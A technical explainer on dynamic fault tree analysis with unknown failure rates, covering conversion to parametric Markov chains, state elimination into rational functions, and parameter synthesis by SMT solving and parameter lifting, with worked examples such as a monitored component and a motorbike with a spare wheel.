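# Dynamic fault trees with uncertain failure rates: parametric Markov chains, parameter synthesis and sampling

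## What is a dynamic fault tree, and what changes when its failure rates are unknown?

Fault tree analysis is a reliability engineering method for working out how failures of individual parts combine to make a whole system fail. The analyst starts with the event to avoid, such as a computer crash or a wrong steering command in a car, and draws a diagram tracing it back to its possible causes. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of over 150 papers, dates the method to the 1960s, when Bell Labs introduced it to analyse a ballistic missile. Engineers now apply it to power plants, aircraft and data centres.

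In an ordinary, or static, fault tree, only the set of failed parts matters. In many safety arrangements, the order of failures matters too. For example, a smoke alarm whose battery dies before a fire leaves the house unprotected, but one that burns after sounding has already given its warning. A dynamic fault tree adds gates that depend on the order of failures, on spares, or on one failure triggering another. Joanne Bechta Dugan and colleagues introduced dynamic fault trees in 1992, according to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), and analysts still commonly solve them by converting them into Markov models.

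The standard calculation needs a number for every component's failure rate. In *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016) remark that analysts rarely have all these numbers in practice. An unknown rate can stay in the calculation as a symbol, and the result is then a formula, a map or a range.

### The gates

Each leaf of the tree is a basic event, usually the failure of one component. The nodes above the leaves are gates, and a gate "fails" when its condition on the nodes beneath it holds. The root, called the top event, represents the failure of the system. The trees considered here don't include repairs, so a node that has failed stays failed.

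Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the static gates with a partly redundant computer:

- An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed: the computer has two processors and stops only when it has lost both.
- An OR gate fails when any input fails: the computer has a single bus, and losing either the bus or the computing units brings it down.
- A voting gate fails when at least *k* of its inputs have failed: the computer has three memory units and can spare one, so *k* is two.

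The priority-AND gate, or PAND, fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving carried out with BMW, uses one to model a switch that hands control from a main driving path to a fallback path. If the switch breaks first and the main path fails later, the car is stuck on the failed path. If the main path fails first, control has already passed to the fallback path when the switch breaks. Once its inputs have failed in the wrong order, a PAND can never fail, a condition known as fail-safe.

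A spare gate describes a component with replacements, and it fails when the part in use has failed and no replacement is left. The documentation of Storm, an open-source program for computing probabilities on such models, gives the example of a motorbike that carries one spare wheel for front and rear. The spare replaces whichever wheel fails first, and the next failure stops the bike. A spare may also fail before it is used. During that time, its failure rate is its normal rate multiplied by a dormancy factor between 0 and 1. A spare with a factor of 0 is cold and cannot fail before use, one with a factor of 1 is hot, and anything between is warm. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) contains a machine-checked proof that the hot spare gate is equivalent to an AND gate, so in the simple case of one component and one spare, only cold and warm spares express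 anything that a static tree cannot.

In a functional-dependency gate, the failure of a trigger causes the dependent components to fail. For example, if two processors depend on one power supply, both fail when it fails. A dependent component therefore fails when the trigger fails or when it would have failed on its own, whichever comes first.

These one-line definitions leave some details open, so two programs can return different numbers for what looks like the same diagram. For example, if one power supply feeds both inputs of a PAND, losing it makes both inputs fail at the same instant. An inclusive PAND fails in this case, but an exclusive one does not. Storm's *DFT Input formats* lists both kinds, but the program analyses only the inclusive one. Sources also disagree about functional dependencies. Ruijters and Stoelinga hold that an OR gate over the component and its trigger can replace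 the dependency in any tree without repair, whereas Ghadhab and colleagues accept this replacement only in static trees.

### From a tree to a Markov chain

A failure rate is the constant chance per unit of time that a working component fails. If the rate is λ, the component has failed by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and its mean lifetime is 1/λ. Because the rate is constant, the component does not age, so one that still works after ten years is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. This is a strong assumption about real hardware, but it makes the mathematics tractable because there is no need to track how long each part has been running. The probabilities of future events depend only on the present state of the parts and, where a gate depends on it, the order of past failures.

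A continuous-time Markov chain has this property. It consists of a set of states and a rate for each jump between them. The rates out of a state add up. If a state has two exits with rates 3 and 5, the chain leaves it at a total rate of 8, stays there for 1/8 of a time unit on average, and takes the first exit with probability 3/8. Lifetimes that follow other distributions, such as the Weibull distribution often chosen for parts that wear out, do not fit this model directly. Storm can read them from a file, but its Markov analysis does not support them.

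Volk and colleagues describe the translation as a search that starts from the state in which every component works. For each component that can fail, the program marks it as failed and goes up the tree, marking as failed every gate whose condition now holds and as fail-safe every gate that can no longer fail. It then goes down the tree and marks as "don't care" each node whose status no longer matters. The result is a new state, and the transition to it has that component's failure rate. The program repeats this from every new state until none are left. The "don't care" marks merge many states that differ only in their past, though the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of basic events.

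A small system shows the procedure at work. A component A fails at rate *a*. A monitor M, which fails at rate *m*, watches A and shuts the system down safely when A fails. The tree is a single PAND with M on the left and A on the right, so the system fails only if M fails before A. The chain has four states:

| State | Monitor M | Component A | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | working | working | to *unwatched* at rate *m*; to *stopped* at rate *a* |
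| Unwatched | failed | working | to *failed* at rate *a* |
| Failed | failed | failed | none |
| Stopped | no longer matters | failed | none |

The system can leave the *watched* state in two ways. If A fails first, the monitor detects it and the system stops safely. The PAND is fail-safe from then on, so it doesn't matter whether M fails later. If M fails first, there is no visible sign, and the system keeps running without protection in the *unwatched* state, where a failure of A is dangerous. Volk and colleagues work through a tree of the same shape with rates of 1 for the left input and 2 for the right. If we read those as *m* = 1 and *a* = 2 per year, the system spends an average of four months in the *watched* state and then moves to *unwatched* one time in three.

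Using a PAND assumes that the danger is over once A has failed under a working monitor. This is reasonable if the monitor shuts the system down for good, but not if it masks the fault while the system keeps running, because the masking could fail later. Ghadhab and colleagues do not use a PAND for hardware faults covered by a fallible safety mechanism because, with a PAND, an error would count as permanently contained whenever the covered fault came first. They instead use a sequence enforcer, an element that excludes certain orders of failure from the model.

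The PAND also means that, over an unlimited period, a *less* reliable component A makes the dangerous outcome *less* likely, because A then tends to fail while the monitor is still working. In a static tree, a higher failure rate never makes the top event less likely. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a higher rate on the right-hand input of a PAND can raise reliability, and they consider such behaviour to be often a sign of a modelling error or a poor design. The model in the monitor example is correct for the failures it covers, but its top event includes only dangerous ones. Someone who had to pay for every safe stop would want a second tree with a different top event.

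### What to measure

Three measures recur in the literature, and they answer different questions.

Unreliability is the probability that the system has failed by the mission time, the fixed period for which it must work. Reliability is one minus unreliability. Regulations tend to use unreliability or a measure derived from it. For the most safety-critical functions in cars, Ghadhab and colleagues take the limit to be 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. They compute the hourly figure by dividing the unreliability over the vehicle's lifetime by the length of that lifetime.

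The eventual failure probability is the probability that the system ever fails, with no deadline. For a static tree whose components all have positive rates, it is always one, because every component eventually fails. With order-dependent gates, it can be less than one. In the monitor example, it is the probability that M fails before A, which is *m*/(*m* + *a*), or one third with the rates above.

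The mean time to failure is the expected time until the system fails, and it makes sense only when failure is certain, as it is for the motorbike. In Storm's example, each of the two mounted wheels has a failure rate of 0.5, and the spare has a rate of 1 in use and 0.1 in storage. The first failure therefore occurs at a total rate of 1.1, after 0.909 time units on average. With probability 10/11, a mounted wheel fails first. The spare replaces it, and the next failure occurs at rate 1.5, after another 0.667 time units on average. With probability 1/11, the stored spare fails first, and the bike runs on its two original wheels for another 1 time unit on average. The mean time to failure is therefore 0.909 + (10/11)(0.667) + (1/11)(1) = 1.606, which matches the value Storm reports. Storm also gives the bike's unreliability at time 1 as 35.78 per cent.

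The monitor example has no mean time to failure in this sense because, with rates 1 and 2, the system has a 2/3 probability of never failing dangerously. For such cases, Volk and colleagues suggest using the mean time to failure given that failure does occur. Here that is 1/3 of a year in the *watched* state plus 1/2 of a year in the *unwatched* state, or ten months.

When the rates are symbols, the eventual failure probability and the mean time to failure are rational functions of the rates, meaning one polynomial divided by another. Unreliability by a fixed time is generally not a rational function, because the rates appear inside exponentials. The synthesis method of Volk and colleagues, which searches for acceptable rates, covers every measure they list except reliability at a given time.

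### Chance and ignorance

All the probabilities so far describe chance. Even someone who knew *m* and *a* exactly could not tell when a particular monitor will fail. Reliability engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about the true value of a rate, and data can reduce it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. They warn that analysts still mix the two in everyday calculations, which can bias the result and lead people to misread it.

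In the monitor example, let *a* be 1 per year, and suppose the analyst thinks *m* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per year. The eventual failure probability is then either about 1 per cent or 50 per cent, with an average of roughly a quarter. That average is a fair probability for a single system but a bad forecast for a fleet of a thousand identical systems, because either about 10 or about 500 of them will fail dangerously, and almost certainly not 250. The average also leaves out the fact that a few years of data on the monitor could be enough to tell which value of *m* is right.

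Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains why component rates are so uncertain. Most events in a risk model are rare, so data are scarce, and the existing records can be ambiguous. For example, a maintenance log does not always show whether a defect would have stopped the part from working in an emergency. The guidance uses a probability distribution to represent what analysts believe about a rate. It also separates parameter uncertainty from two other kinds of epistemic uncertainty, which concern the choice of model and what the model omits. Symbolic rates help only with parameter uncertainty. If the PAND is the wrong gate for the monitor, even a perfect treatment of *m* and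 *a* will not reveal the error.

### Symbols in place of rates

A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain whose rates or probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) defines the continuous-time version as a finite set of states, an initial distribution over those states, a list of parameters, and a function that gives each pair of states a transition rate that is a polynomial in the parameters. The table for the monitor meets this definition. Its parameters are *m* and *a*, and each of its rates is a polynomial consisting of a single parameter.

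A valuation assigns a number to every parameter. Putting *m* = 0.01 and *a* = 1 into the table yields an ordinary chain that any standard program can solve. The solution function maps each valuation to the resulting value of the measure. Most of what an analyst wants to know about an uncertain system concerns the shape of this function.

A region is a set of valuations, usually a box with one interval per parameter. For the monitor, a region might let *m* range from 0.001 to 0.1 per year and *a* from 0.5 to 2. Even this small box contains infinitely many chains, so no one can check them one at a time. The box should also exclude zero. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) admits only regions in which no transition vanishes. In the monitor example, the expression *m*/(*m* + *a*) equals one at *a* = 0, but the true eventual failure probability is zero, because a component that never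 fails cannot bring the system down. Setting *a* to zero removes a transition from the chain, and the formula is valid only when that transition is present.

Several components can share a parameter. If the designer adds a second monitor of the same make, both monitors have the same unknown rate *m*, and while both work the first monitor failure arrives at rate 2*m*. Using separate parameters *m*₁ and *m*₂ would allow the two rates to be very different, which contradicts what the analyst believes. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and say that when the rates of several components come from the same data, each sampling run must give all of them the same value. If subgroups have their own data, each subgroup gets its own parameter. For any given *m* the monitors' failure times are still independent, so a shared cause of failure, such as a common power supply,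 has to be modelled separately in the tree.

The analyst can use the symbolic chain to ask what formula connects the rates to the measure of interest, and which rates are acceptable. For a version of the motorbike with two unknown rates, Volk and colleagues answer the second question with a map of boxes where the mean time to failure is guaranteed to be above 1.5, boxes where it is guaranteed to be below, and an undecided remainder. A stricter question is whether a requirement holds at every valuation in a given region, which *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) addresses for discrete-time chains. If the analyst has a distribution over the rates and not just a box, they can ask how uncertain the answer is. Badings and colleagues approach this by sampling valuations and solving the chain for each. The analyst can also ask which rate matters most, because, as Li and colleagues point out,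 this tells engineers where to collect data next.

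## How does a tree with symbolic rates become a formula?

A program can find the formula by state elimination, which deletes the states of the Markov chain one at a time. Whenever the program deletes a state, it reroutes the paths through that state so that the chance of reaching system failure stays the same. When only the starting state and the end states remain, the expression on the arrow from start to failure is the formula. State elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it works on symbols as well as numbers.

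### Removing states one at a time

The eventual failure probability depends only on where the chain goes from each state, not on how long it stays there. The program therefore divides each rate out of a state by the state's total exit rate to get the probability of that jump. In the monitor example, the *watched* state has a total exit rate of *m* + *a*, so the chain jumps from it to *unwatched* with probability *m*/(*m* + *a*) and to *stopped* with probability *a*/(*m* + *a*). The *unwatched* state has a single exit, so the chain jumps from it to *failed* with probability 1.

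The program then picks a state *s* to remove. For every state *u* that can jump to *s*, and every state *v* that *s* can jump to, it replaces the probability of jumping from *u* to *v* with

P(*u*,*v*) + P(*u*,*s*) · P(*s*,*v*) / (1 − P(*s*,*s*)).

The first term is the direct jump, if there was one, and the second is the detour through *s*. The chain may jump from *s* back to itself any number of times before it leaves, and dividing by 1 − P(*s*,*s*) adds up all these possibilities. *PROPhESY*, by Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, gives the rule in this form.

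In the monitor example, *unwatched* is the only state to remove. It has no loop, and *watched* has no direct jump to *failed*, so the new probability of that jump is 0 + *m*/(*m* + *a*) × 1 = *m*/(*m* + *a*).

A fault tree without repair never produces a loop, because every jump adds a failure. Other systems have loops, and Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) solve an example in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability *x* and otherwise to a dead end. State 2 leads back to state 1 with probability *y* and otherwise to the target. Removing state 2 gives state 1 a direct jump to the target, with probability *x*(1 − *y*), and a loop with probability *xy*. Allowing for the loop, the probability of reaching the target from state 1 is *x*(1 − *y*)/(1 − *xy*), which is one third when *x* and *y* are both one half.

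### Keeping track of time

To compute the mean time to failure, the program also records the average time the chain spends in each state, which is one divided by the state's total exit rate. When the program removes a state, it adds that state's time to each predecessor's time, weighted by the probability of jumping from the predecessor to the removed state.

A component with failure rate *x* has a cold spare with failure rate *y*. The chain spends an average time of 1/*x* in the state where the original component is in use and 1/*y* in the state where the spare is in use. It always passes from the first state to the second, so removing the second adds all of 1/*y* to the first state's average time. The mean time to failure is therefore 1/*x* + 1/*y*, or (*x* + *y*)/(*xy*) as a single fraction.

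The motorbike from the previous section takes a little more work. Let *w* be the failure rate of each mounted wheel and *r* the rate of the spare in use, and let the stored spare fail at a tenth of *r*. The total exit rate is 2*w* + *r*/10 at the start, *w* + *r* once the spare has replaced a wheel, and 2*w* if the stored spare fails first. Elimination gives

mean time to failure = (60*w*² + 21*wr* + *r*²) / (2*w*(*w* + *r*)(20*w* + *r*)).

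With *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 1 this is 26.5/16.5 = 1.606, the same value as before.

### Why the result is always a ratio of polynomials

The rates are polynomials in the parameters. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two ratios of polynomials gives another ratio of polynomials, and the program performs a finite number of these operations because the chain has a finite number of states.

Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, give a second argument from linear algebra. Each state has an unknown *p*, the probability of eventually reaching failure from there. For the monitor, the equations are (*m* + *a*) · *p*(watched) = *m* · *p*(unwatched) and *a* · *p*(unwatched) = *a*. By Cramer's rule, each unknown equals one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a sum of products of the coefficients, so polynomial coefficients give polynomial determinants.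 For *p*(watched), the determinants are *ma* and (*m* + *a*)*a*, and cancelling the common factor *a* leaves *m*/(*m* + *a*).

The mean time to failure satisfies equations of the same kind, with a waiting time added to each. This argument does not apply to the probability of failure by a fixed deadline, because that probability satisfies differential equations in time.

For fault trees without repair, the linear algebra also gives the denominator in advance, which leaves the numerator as the hard part of the calculation. If we list the states by how many components have failed, every jump leads further down the list, so the determinant is the product of the total exit rates. In the motorbike's denominator, for example, the three brackets are the exit rates of the three working states, apart from a factor of ten.

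### From Daws to PROPhESY

Conrado Daws proposed the method in 2004, and another group independently found that these probabilities are rational functions. Daws used automata theory, which studies simple machines that read strings of symbols. He treated each jump of the Markov chain as a symbol and computed a regular expression, which describes every route to the target. He then evaluated the expression to get the formula.

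In *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models*, Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang (2010) found that the regular expression was the bottleneck, because it could become enormous before the program began to evaluate it. They left it out and put the rational functions directly on the jumps, as in the examples above, so that terms can cancel at every step. This technique became the basis of the tool PARAM, and the developers of PRISM, another program for analysing probabilistic models, later adopted it.

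PROPhESY followed in 2015. It eliminates states in a more carefully chosen order, handles tightly connected parts of the chain separately, and stores polynomials partly factorised, which makes common factors easier to find. Dehnert and colleagues compared the three tools on a model of a file-transfer protocol with 20,744 states. Computing the formula took PRISM 1,237 seconds, PARAM 32 and PROPhESY 8. Dehnert and colleagues also found that PARAM returned wrong results on some case studies under certain settings, so it is sensible to check a symbolic result against an ordinary numerical run at a few parameter values.

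### Elimination without fractions

State elimination is essentially Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, applied to symbolic expressions. Each step creates fractions, which can grow exponentially if the program never simplifies them. Simplifying them requires repeatedly finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which is slow when there are two or more parameters.

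Fraction-free elimination avoids both problems. It clears each column by cross-multiplying, so no fractions appear, and then divides by the pivot (the diagonal entry used to clear a column) from the step before. This division never leaves a remainder. For example, in the matrix with rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 4), clearing the first column leaves the rows (5, 3) and (1, 7). Cross-multiplying again gives 5 × 7 − 3 × 1 = 32, and dividing by the first pivot, 2, gives the determinant, 16. When the entries are polynomials, cross-multiplying alone can double their degree at every step, but the division keeps the degree after *k* steps to at most *k* + 1 times the original degree. The technique probably goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Camille Jordan, but Hutschenreiter and colleagues knew of no earlier use on parametric Markov chains.

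They added it to Storm and compared it with Storm's two existing solvers. It did best on small chains with a separate parameter on every possible jump. With 5 states and 30 parameters, it took about 2 seconds, while the others took more than 40. With 6 states and 42 parameters, it was the only one to finish within half an hour. It did badly on a large chain with few jumps per state, a model of an anonymity protocol with 2,928 equations, where it took 1,272 seconds and the existing solvers took about 6. Part of that gap arose because the new code was a first version that stored every zero in the matrix.

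A fault tree's chain is much more like the anonymity protocol's, since each state has roughly one outgoing transition for each component that can still fail, and there may be thousands of states. State elimination is therefore the more natural choice for fault trees, and Jansen and colleagues report that it is faster than Gaussian elimination in most cases.

### Fault trees with symbolic rates

Volk and colleagues applied these methods to dynamic fault trees in 2016. Their program translates a tree into a parametric Markov chain and passes it to PROPhESY, which returns the formula. To their knowledge, this was the first technique for finding acceptable failure rates in such trees.

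The program accepts all the gates from the previous section and two more. A priority-OR gate fails only if its leftmost input fails before any of the others. A probabilistic dependency is a functional dependency in which the trigger's failure makes the dependent component fail with probability *p*. Failure rates and these probabilities can be polynomials in the parameters, so one component can have rate λ and another 2λ.

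If a trigger brings down two components at once, the model may leave open which fails first, and the order can affect the outcome. The symbolic analysis covers only trees in which no such choice remains after simplification. According to Volk and colleagues, this includes the vast majority of trees in the literature.

The program computes seven measures, and symbolic rates work for six of them:

| Measure | What it tells the analyst | Symbolic rates |
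|---|---|---|
| Reliability at time *t* | chance that the system still works at *t* | no |
| Eventual failure probability | chance that the system ever fails | yes |
| Mean time to failure | average time until failure | yes |
| Variance of the time to failure | how widely failure times spread | yes |
| Expected number of faults before failure | how many faults occur before the system fails | yes |
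| Fussell-Vesely importance | chance that a given component has failed when the system fails | yes |
| Criticality importance | chance that a given component's failure is what brings the system down | yes |

Volk and colleagues left the one exception, reliability at a given time, for future work.

Their main symbolic test was the Hypothetical Example Computer System (HECS), a standard benchmark from NASA's fault tree handbook. It has two processors with a shared spare, five memory units, two buses, and an operator interface made of hardware and software. The version in Storm's documentation has 12 basic events and 1,426 states. When every rate is a number, Storm computes the mean time to failure, 573.7 time units, in about 0.02 seconds. Volk and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute a formula for HECS, and its numerator had more than 400 terms.

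In the paper's experiments, finding acceptable rates worked for trees with up to 20 basic events and three unknown rates. This was enough for the original examples in the literature, but the paper describes anything much larger as an open problem, because the parameters appear throughout the state space. An unknown probability in a protocol model may appear on only a few jumps, whereas a component's failure rate in a fault tree appears in every state where that component can still fail and its failure still matters. The rate is also part of each such state's total exit rate, so it affects the probability of every other jump out of that state.

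The mean time to failure is also harder to compute, because it can't be calculated from the mean times of the tree's parts alone, so Storm has to analyse the full chain. To find the reliability of HECS at time 500, Storm can analyse independent parts of the tree separately and combine the results, and none of the chains has more than five states.

### A mean time to failure that falls and then rises

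Even a very small tree can produce a formula with an unexpected shape. Volk and colleagues plot the mean time to failure of a tree with two fixed rates, 1 and 100, and an unknown rate *x* for component D. The curve is not monotonic, meaning it rises over some ranges of *x* and falls over others.

The monitor example can show how this happens, with the same two numbers. Suppose that the monitor switches A off when A fails, and that the system can then run on without it. Add a component C whose failure always brings the system down. Let C fail at rate 1 and the monitor at rate 100, and leave A's rate *a* unknown. Elimination gives

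mean time to failure = ((1 + *a*)² + 100) / ((1 + *a*)(101 + *a*)).

When *a* is close to zero, A hardly ever fails, so the system lasts until C fails, after about 1 time unit. At *a* = 10, the monitor usually fails first and A follows soon after, which cuts the mean time to failure to 0.18. As *a* grows further, A more often fails while the monitor is still working, which does no harm, so the mean time to failure rises back towards 1.

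If the system must last at least half a time unit on average, *a* has to be below about 1.04 or above about 97. An analyst who checked only *a* = 1 and *a* = 100 would find both acceptable and could wrongly conclude that every value in between is too.

### Why formulas grow

Some formulas are long no matter which algorithm computes them. Jansen and colleagues describe a family of chains with *n* parameters and only *n* + 2 states whose solution function is the product (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *xₙ*). Multiplied out, it has 2ⁿ terms, which is 1,024 for ten parameters and over a million for twenty. In general, the time needed to compute the formula is exponential in the number of parameters but only polynomial in the number of states. An analyst can therefore greatly reduce computation time by giving identical components the same parameter, provided that this reflects what is known about them.

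The factorised version is only *n* brackets long, so the growth in this family comes from multiplying out. Storm's documentation gives another example, in which a protocol sends a file in two pieces over unreliable channels and tries each piece up to five times. If *q* is the probability that one attempt succeeds, Storm's formula for the probability of an error is a polynomial with ten terms, powers of *q* up to the tenth, and coefficients as large as 250. The polynomial equals 1 − (1 − (1 − *q*)⁵)², which is easy to understand: a piece fails if all five attempts fail, and the transfer succeeds only if both pieces get through.

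The order in which the program removes states also makes a large difference. Finding the best order is NP-hard for the closely related problem of turning an automaton into a regular expression, so programs choose the order by rules of thumb, such as counting the jumps into each state.

With good rules, even very large formulas can be manageable. Jansen and colleagues report that the solution function for a circuit model with about 300,000 states had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. For a network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters, the function had about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. These are much bigger than the HECS formula, so the 2016 limit of three unknown rates does not apply to parametric Markov chains in general. However, each parameter in that network affects a few probabilities, whereas a failure rate affects a large part of the chain.

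### What the formula is good for

Once we have the formula, we can try new rates just by substituting them into it. Suppose the motorbike's designer can afford either mounted wheels that fail half as often or a spare that fails half as often. The better mounted wheels (*w* = 0.25) give a mean time to failure of 2.67, while the better spare (*r* = 0.5) gives 1.95, so the mounted wheels are the better purchase.

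The formula also has exact derivatives. For the monitor, the derivative of *m*/(*m* + *a*) is *a*/(*m* + *a*)² with respect to *m* and −*m*/(*m* + *a*)² with respect to *a*. The second is negative for all positive rates, which confirms that a less reliable component A makes dangerous failure less likely. PROPhESY computes such derivatives, which help identify the unknown rate that matters most. A solver can also use the formula to prove that a target holds throughout a region, which testing individual values cannot do.

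For a moderate number of trial values, Dehnert and colleagues found it faster to put the numbers into the chain and solve it afresh each time, because computing the rational function takes so long. The function is worth computing when there are very many values to try, or when the analyst needs a proof.

Long formulas can also give wrong results because of rounding. In the file-transfer example, if *q* is 0.999, the true probability of an error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A computer that evaluates the ten-term version in standard floating-point arithmetic adds and subtracts numbers in the hundreds, and its rounding errors can be around 10⁻¹⁴, which is larger than the answer. This matters in practice because safety engineers often work with very small probabilities. PROPhESY avoids the problem by calculating with exact fractions.

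### Current software

Storm's program for parametric models still has a mode that computes solution functions. Storm documents fault trees on a separate page, where every example uses numerical rates. Symbolic trees are accessible through Storm's Python interface, stormpy, whose release notes for version 1.7.0 (July 2022) list a tool for putting numbers into a parametric dynamic fault tree. Storm 1.12.0, released in March 2026, improved the verification of parametric Markov models in general. The announcement of Storm 1.14.0, from August 2026, highlights a new optimisation solver and reorganised settings, but nothing specific to fault trees.

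PRISM has the same limitation as the 2016 method. For continuous-time chains with parameters, its manual page *Parametric Model Checking* lists probabilities without a deadline, long-run probabilities and expected rewards, but not the probability of failure by a given time.

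## Which failure rates keep the system within its target?

Designers often have a target before they have the rates. For example, they know that at most 1 per cent of systems may ever fail dangerously, and they want to know how good the parts have to be. Parameter synthesis means finding the valuations for which the system meets such a target. Jansen and colleagues describe several versions of the problem, and three of them matter most here:

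- Feasibility: find one valuation that meets the target. This is enough for a designer who is free to choose the parts.
- Region verification: show that every valuation in a region meets the target. A designer needs this if a supplier promises only that a rate lies within some interval.
- Partitioning: divide a region into parts where every valuation meets the target, parts where none does, and an undecided remainder.

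An exact partition leaves no part of the region undecided, but its border is usually a curve with a complicated equation. Most programs instead use boxes that cover a large share of the region, often 95 per cent.

### The monitor example by hand

In the monitor example, the probability that the monitor M fails before the component A is *m*/(*m* + *a*). Suppose this must be at most 1 per cent. Multiplying both sides of *m*/(*m* + *a*) ≤ 1/100 by 100(*m* + *a*) gives 100*m* ≤ *m* + *a*, so

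*a* ≥ 99*m*.

This inequality solves all three problems. For feasibility, *m* = 0.01 and *a* = 1 per year satisfy it, with a probability of 0.99 per cent. For verification, the box in which *m* lies between 0.001 and 0.1 and *a* between 0.5 and 2 fails as a whole, because the probability is about 17 per cent at *m* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5.

To partition the box, we can cut it at *m* = 0.005 and *m* = 0.021. Every valuation with *m* up to 0.005 meets the target, because 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 is less than the lowest value of *a*. No valuation with *m* of 0.021 or more meets it, because 99 × 0.021 = 2.079 is more than the highest value of *a*. The strip between the cuts contains valuations of both kinds. We can cut the strip into smaller boxes, but some boxes along the border between the two kinds will always remain undecided, because the border slants and the boxes' sides are parallel to the axes.

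The accepted part is about 4 per cent of the box, the rejected part 80 per cent and the undecided part 16 per cent. These figures measure area, not probability, and they depend on the scale. If *m* is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.001 to 0.01 takes up as much room as 0.01 to 0.1, the same three parts make up 35, 34 and 31 per cent. When rates range over several orders of magnitude, "95 per cent decided" therefore means little without knowing which scale the program used.

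### Why a less reliable component looks safer

The inequality sets a *lower* limit on *a*, because a component that fails sooner is more likely to fail while the monitor still works. With *m* = 0.01, a component that fails every two years on average (*a* = 0.5) misses the target, at 1.96 per cent, while one that fails every year (*a* = 1) meets it. A program that searches for acceptable rates could therefore select the component that fails more often.

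The calculation is correct, but the measure doesn't account for how long the system runs. The system runs for an average of one year before A fails with *a* = 1, and two years with *a* = 0.5. If the owner replaces every stopped system with a new one, the average number of dangerous failures per year of operation is *a* × *m*/(*m* + *a*). This is 0.0098 for the better component and 0.0099 for the worse one, so the worse component no longer looks safer.

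A designer can prevent such recommendations by adding a second requirement. If the system must also run for at least a year on average, *a* can be at most 1. Since *a* ≥ 99*m*, *m* can then be at most 1/99, so the monitor's mean lifetime must be at least 99 years.

### Testing the formula with a solver

Most formulas are too long to rearrange by hand. A program can instead pass the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which either finds numbers that satisfy a set of polynomial inequalities or proves that none exist. To verify a region, the program has the solver search the region for a valuation that *misses* the target. For the accepted strip in the monitor example, the solver would search for *m* between 0.001 and 0.005 and *a* between 0.5 and 2 with 99*m* > *a*. No such numbers exist, so the whole strip meets the target. To reject a region, the program has the solver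 search for a valuation that meets the target. If none exists, the whole region misses the target.

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, by Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, also describes a version that doesn't use the formula. Instead, the solver receives one equation per state of the chain, which avoids a very long expression but adds an unknown for every state.

To partition the parameter space, the program repeats the test on many boxes. For each box, it starts from the hypothesis that all valuations are acceptable or that all are unacceptable, perhaps after trying a few of them, and it changes the box if the solver finds a counterexample.

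Volk and colleagues drew their 2016 map of the motorbike this way. Green boxes mark a mean time to failure above 1.5, red boxes mark one below 1.5, and white areas are undecided. One mounted wheel has an unknown failure rate *x*, the other a rate of 1, and the spare an unknown rate *y*.

We can work out two such boxes by hand if we assume that the spare is cold. State elimination then gives

mean time to failure = (1 + *x*/(1 + *y*) + 1/(*x* + *y*)) / (1 + *x*),

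which falls as either rate rises. The box where *x* and *y* are both at most 0.5 is green, because even its worst corner gives 1.56. The box where both are at least 0.6 is red, because even its best corner gives 1.38.

The solver method also decided 90 per cent of the parameter space within four minutes for HECS, the example computer system from NASA's handbook.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting needs neither a formula nor an SMT solver. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. They adapted the idea from work on continuous-time models of biochemical systems, where it also applies to deadlines. It has four steps:

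1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter. In reality a parameter has the same value everywhere, but the calculation now allows a different value in each state, as long as it lies in the interval.
2. Keep only the two ends of the interval. If all the other copies stay fixed, the result either only rises or only falls as one copy increases, so the extreme results occur at the ends.
3. Solve the resulting Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain where some states offer a choice between several sets of probabilities. Standard algorithms find the highest and lowest results that any combination of choices can produce.
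4. Compare these bounds with the target. If the target is an upper limit, accept the region when the highest result is within it, and reject the region when even the lowest result is above it. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the calculation on each piece.

The true values always lie between the bounds, because using the same value in every state is one of the allowed combinations. However, the bounds can be loose. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability *p*, between 0.2 and 0.8, and we want the probability of heads followed by tails. This is *p*(1 − *p*), whose true maximum is 0.25, at *p* = 0.5. Lifting uses *p* = 0.8 for the first toss and *p* = 0.2 for the second, which gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

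Splitting the interval at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.40, which is 0.5 × 0.8 on the lower half and 0.8 × 0.5 on the upper half. Six pieces are enough to prove a target of at most 0.3. Quartering the interval gives bounds of 0.28 for the two outer pieces and 0.325 for the two inner ones, and halving the inner ones brings their bounds below 0.29. No number of splits can prove a target of at most 0.25, because every interval that contains 0.5 has a bound above 0.25.

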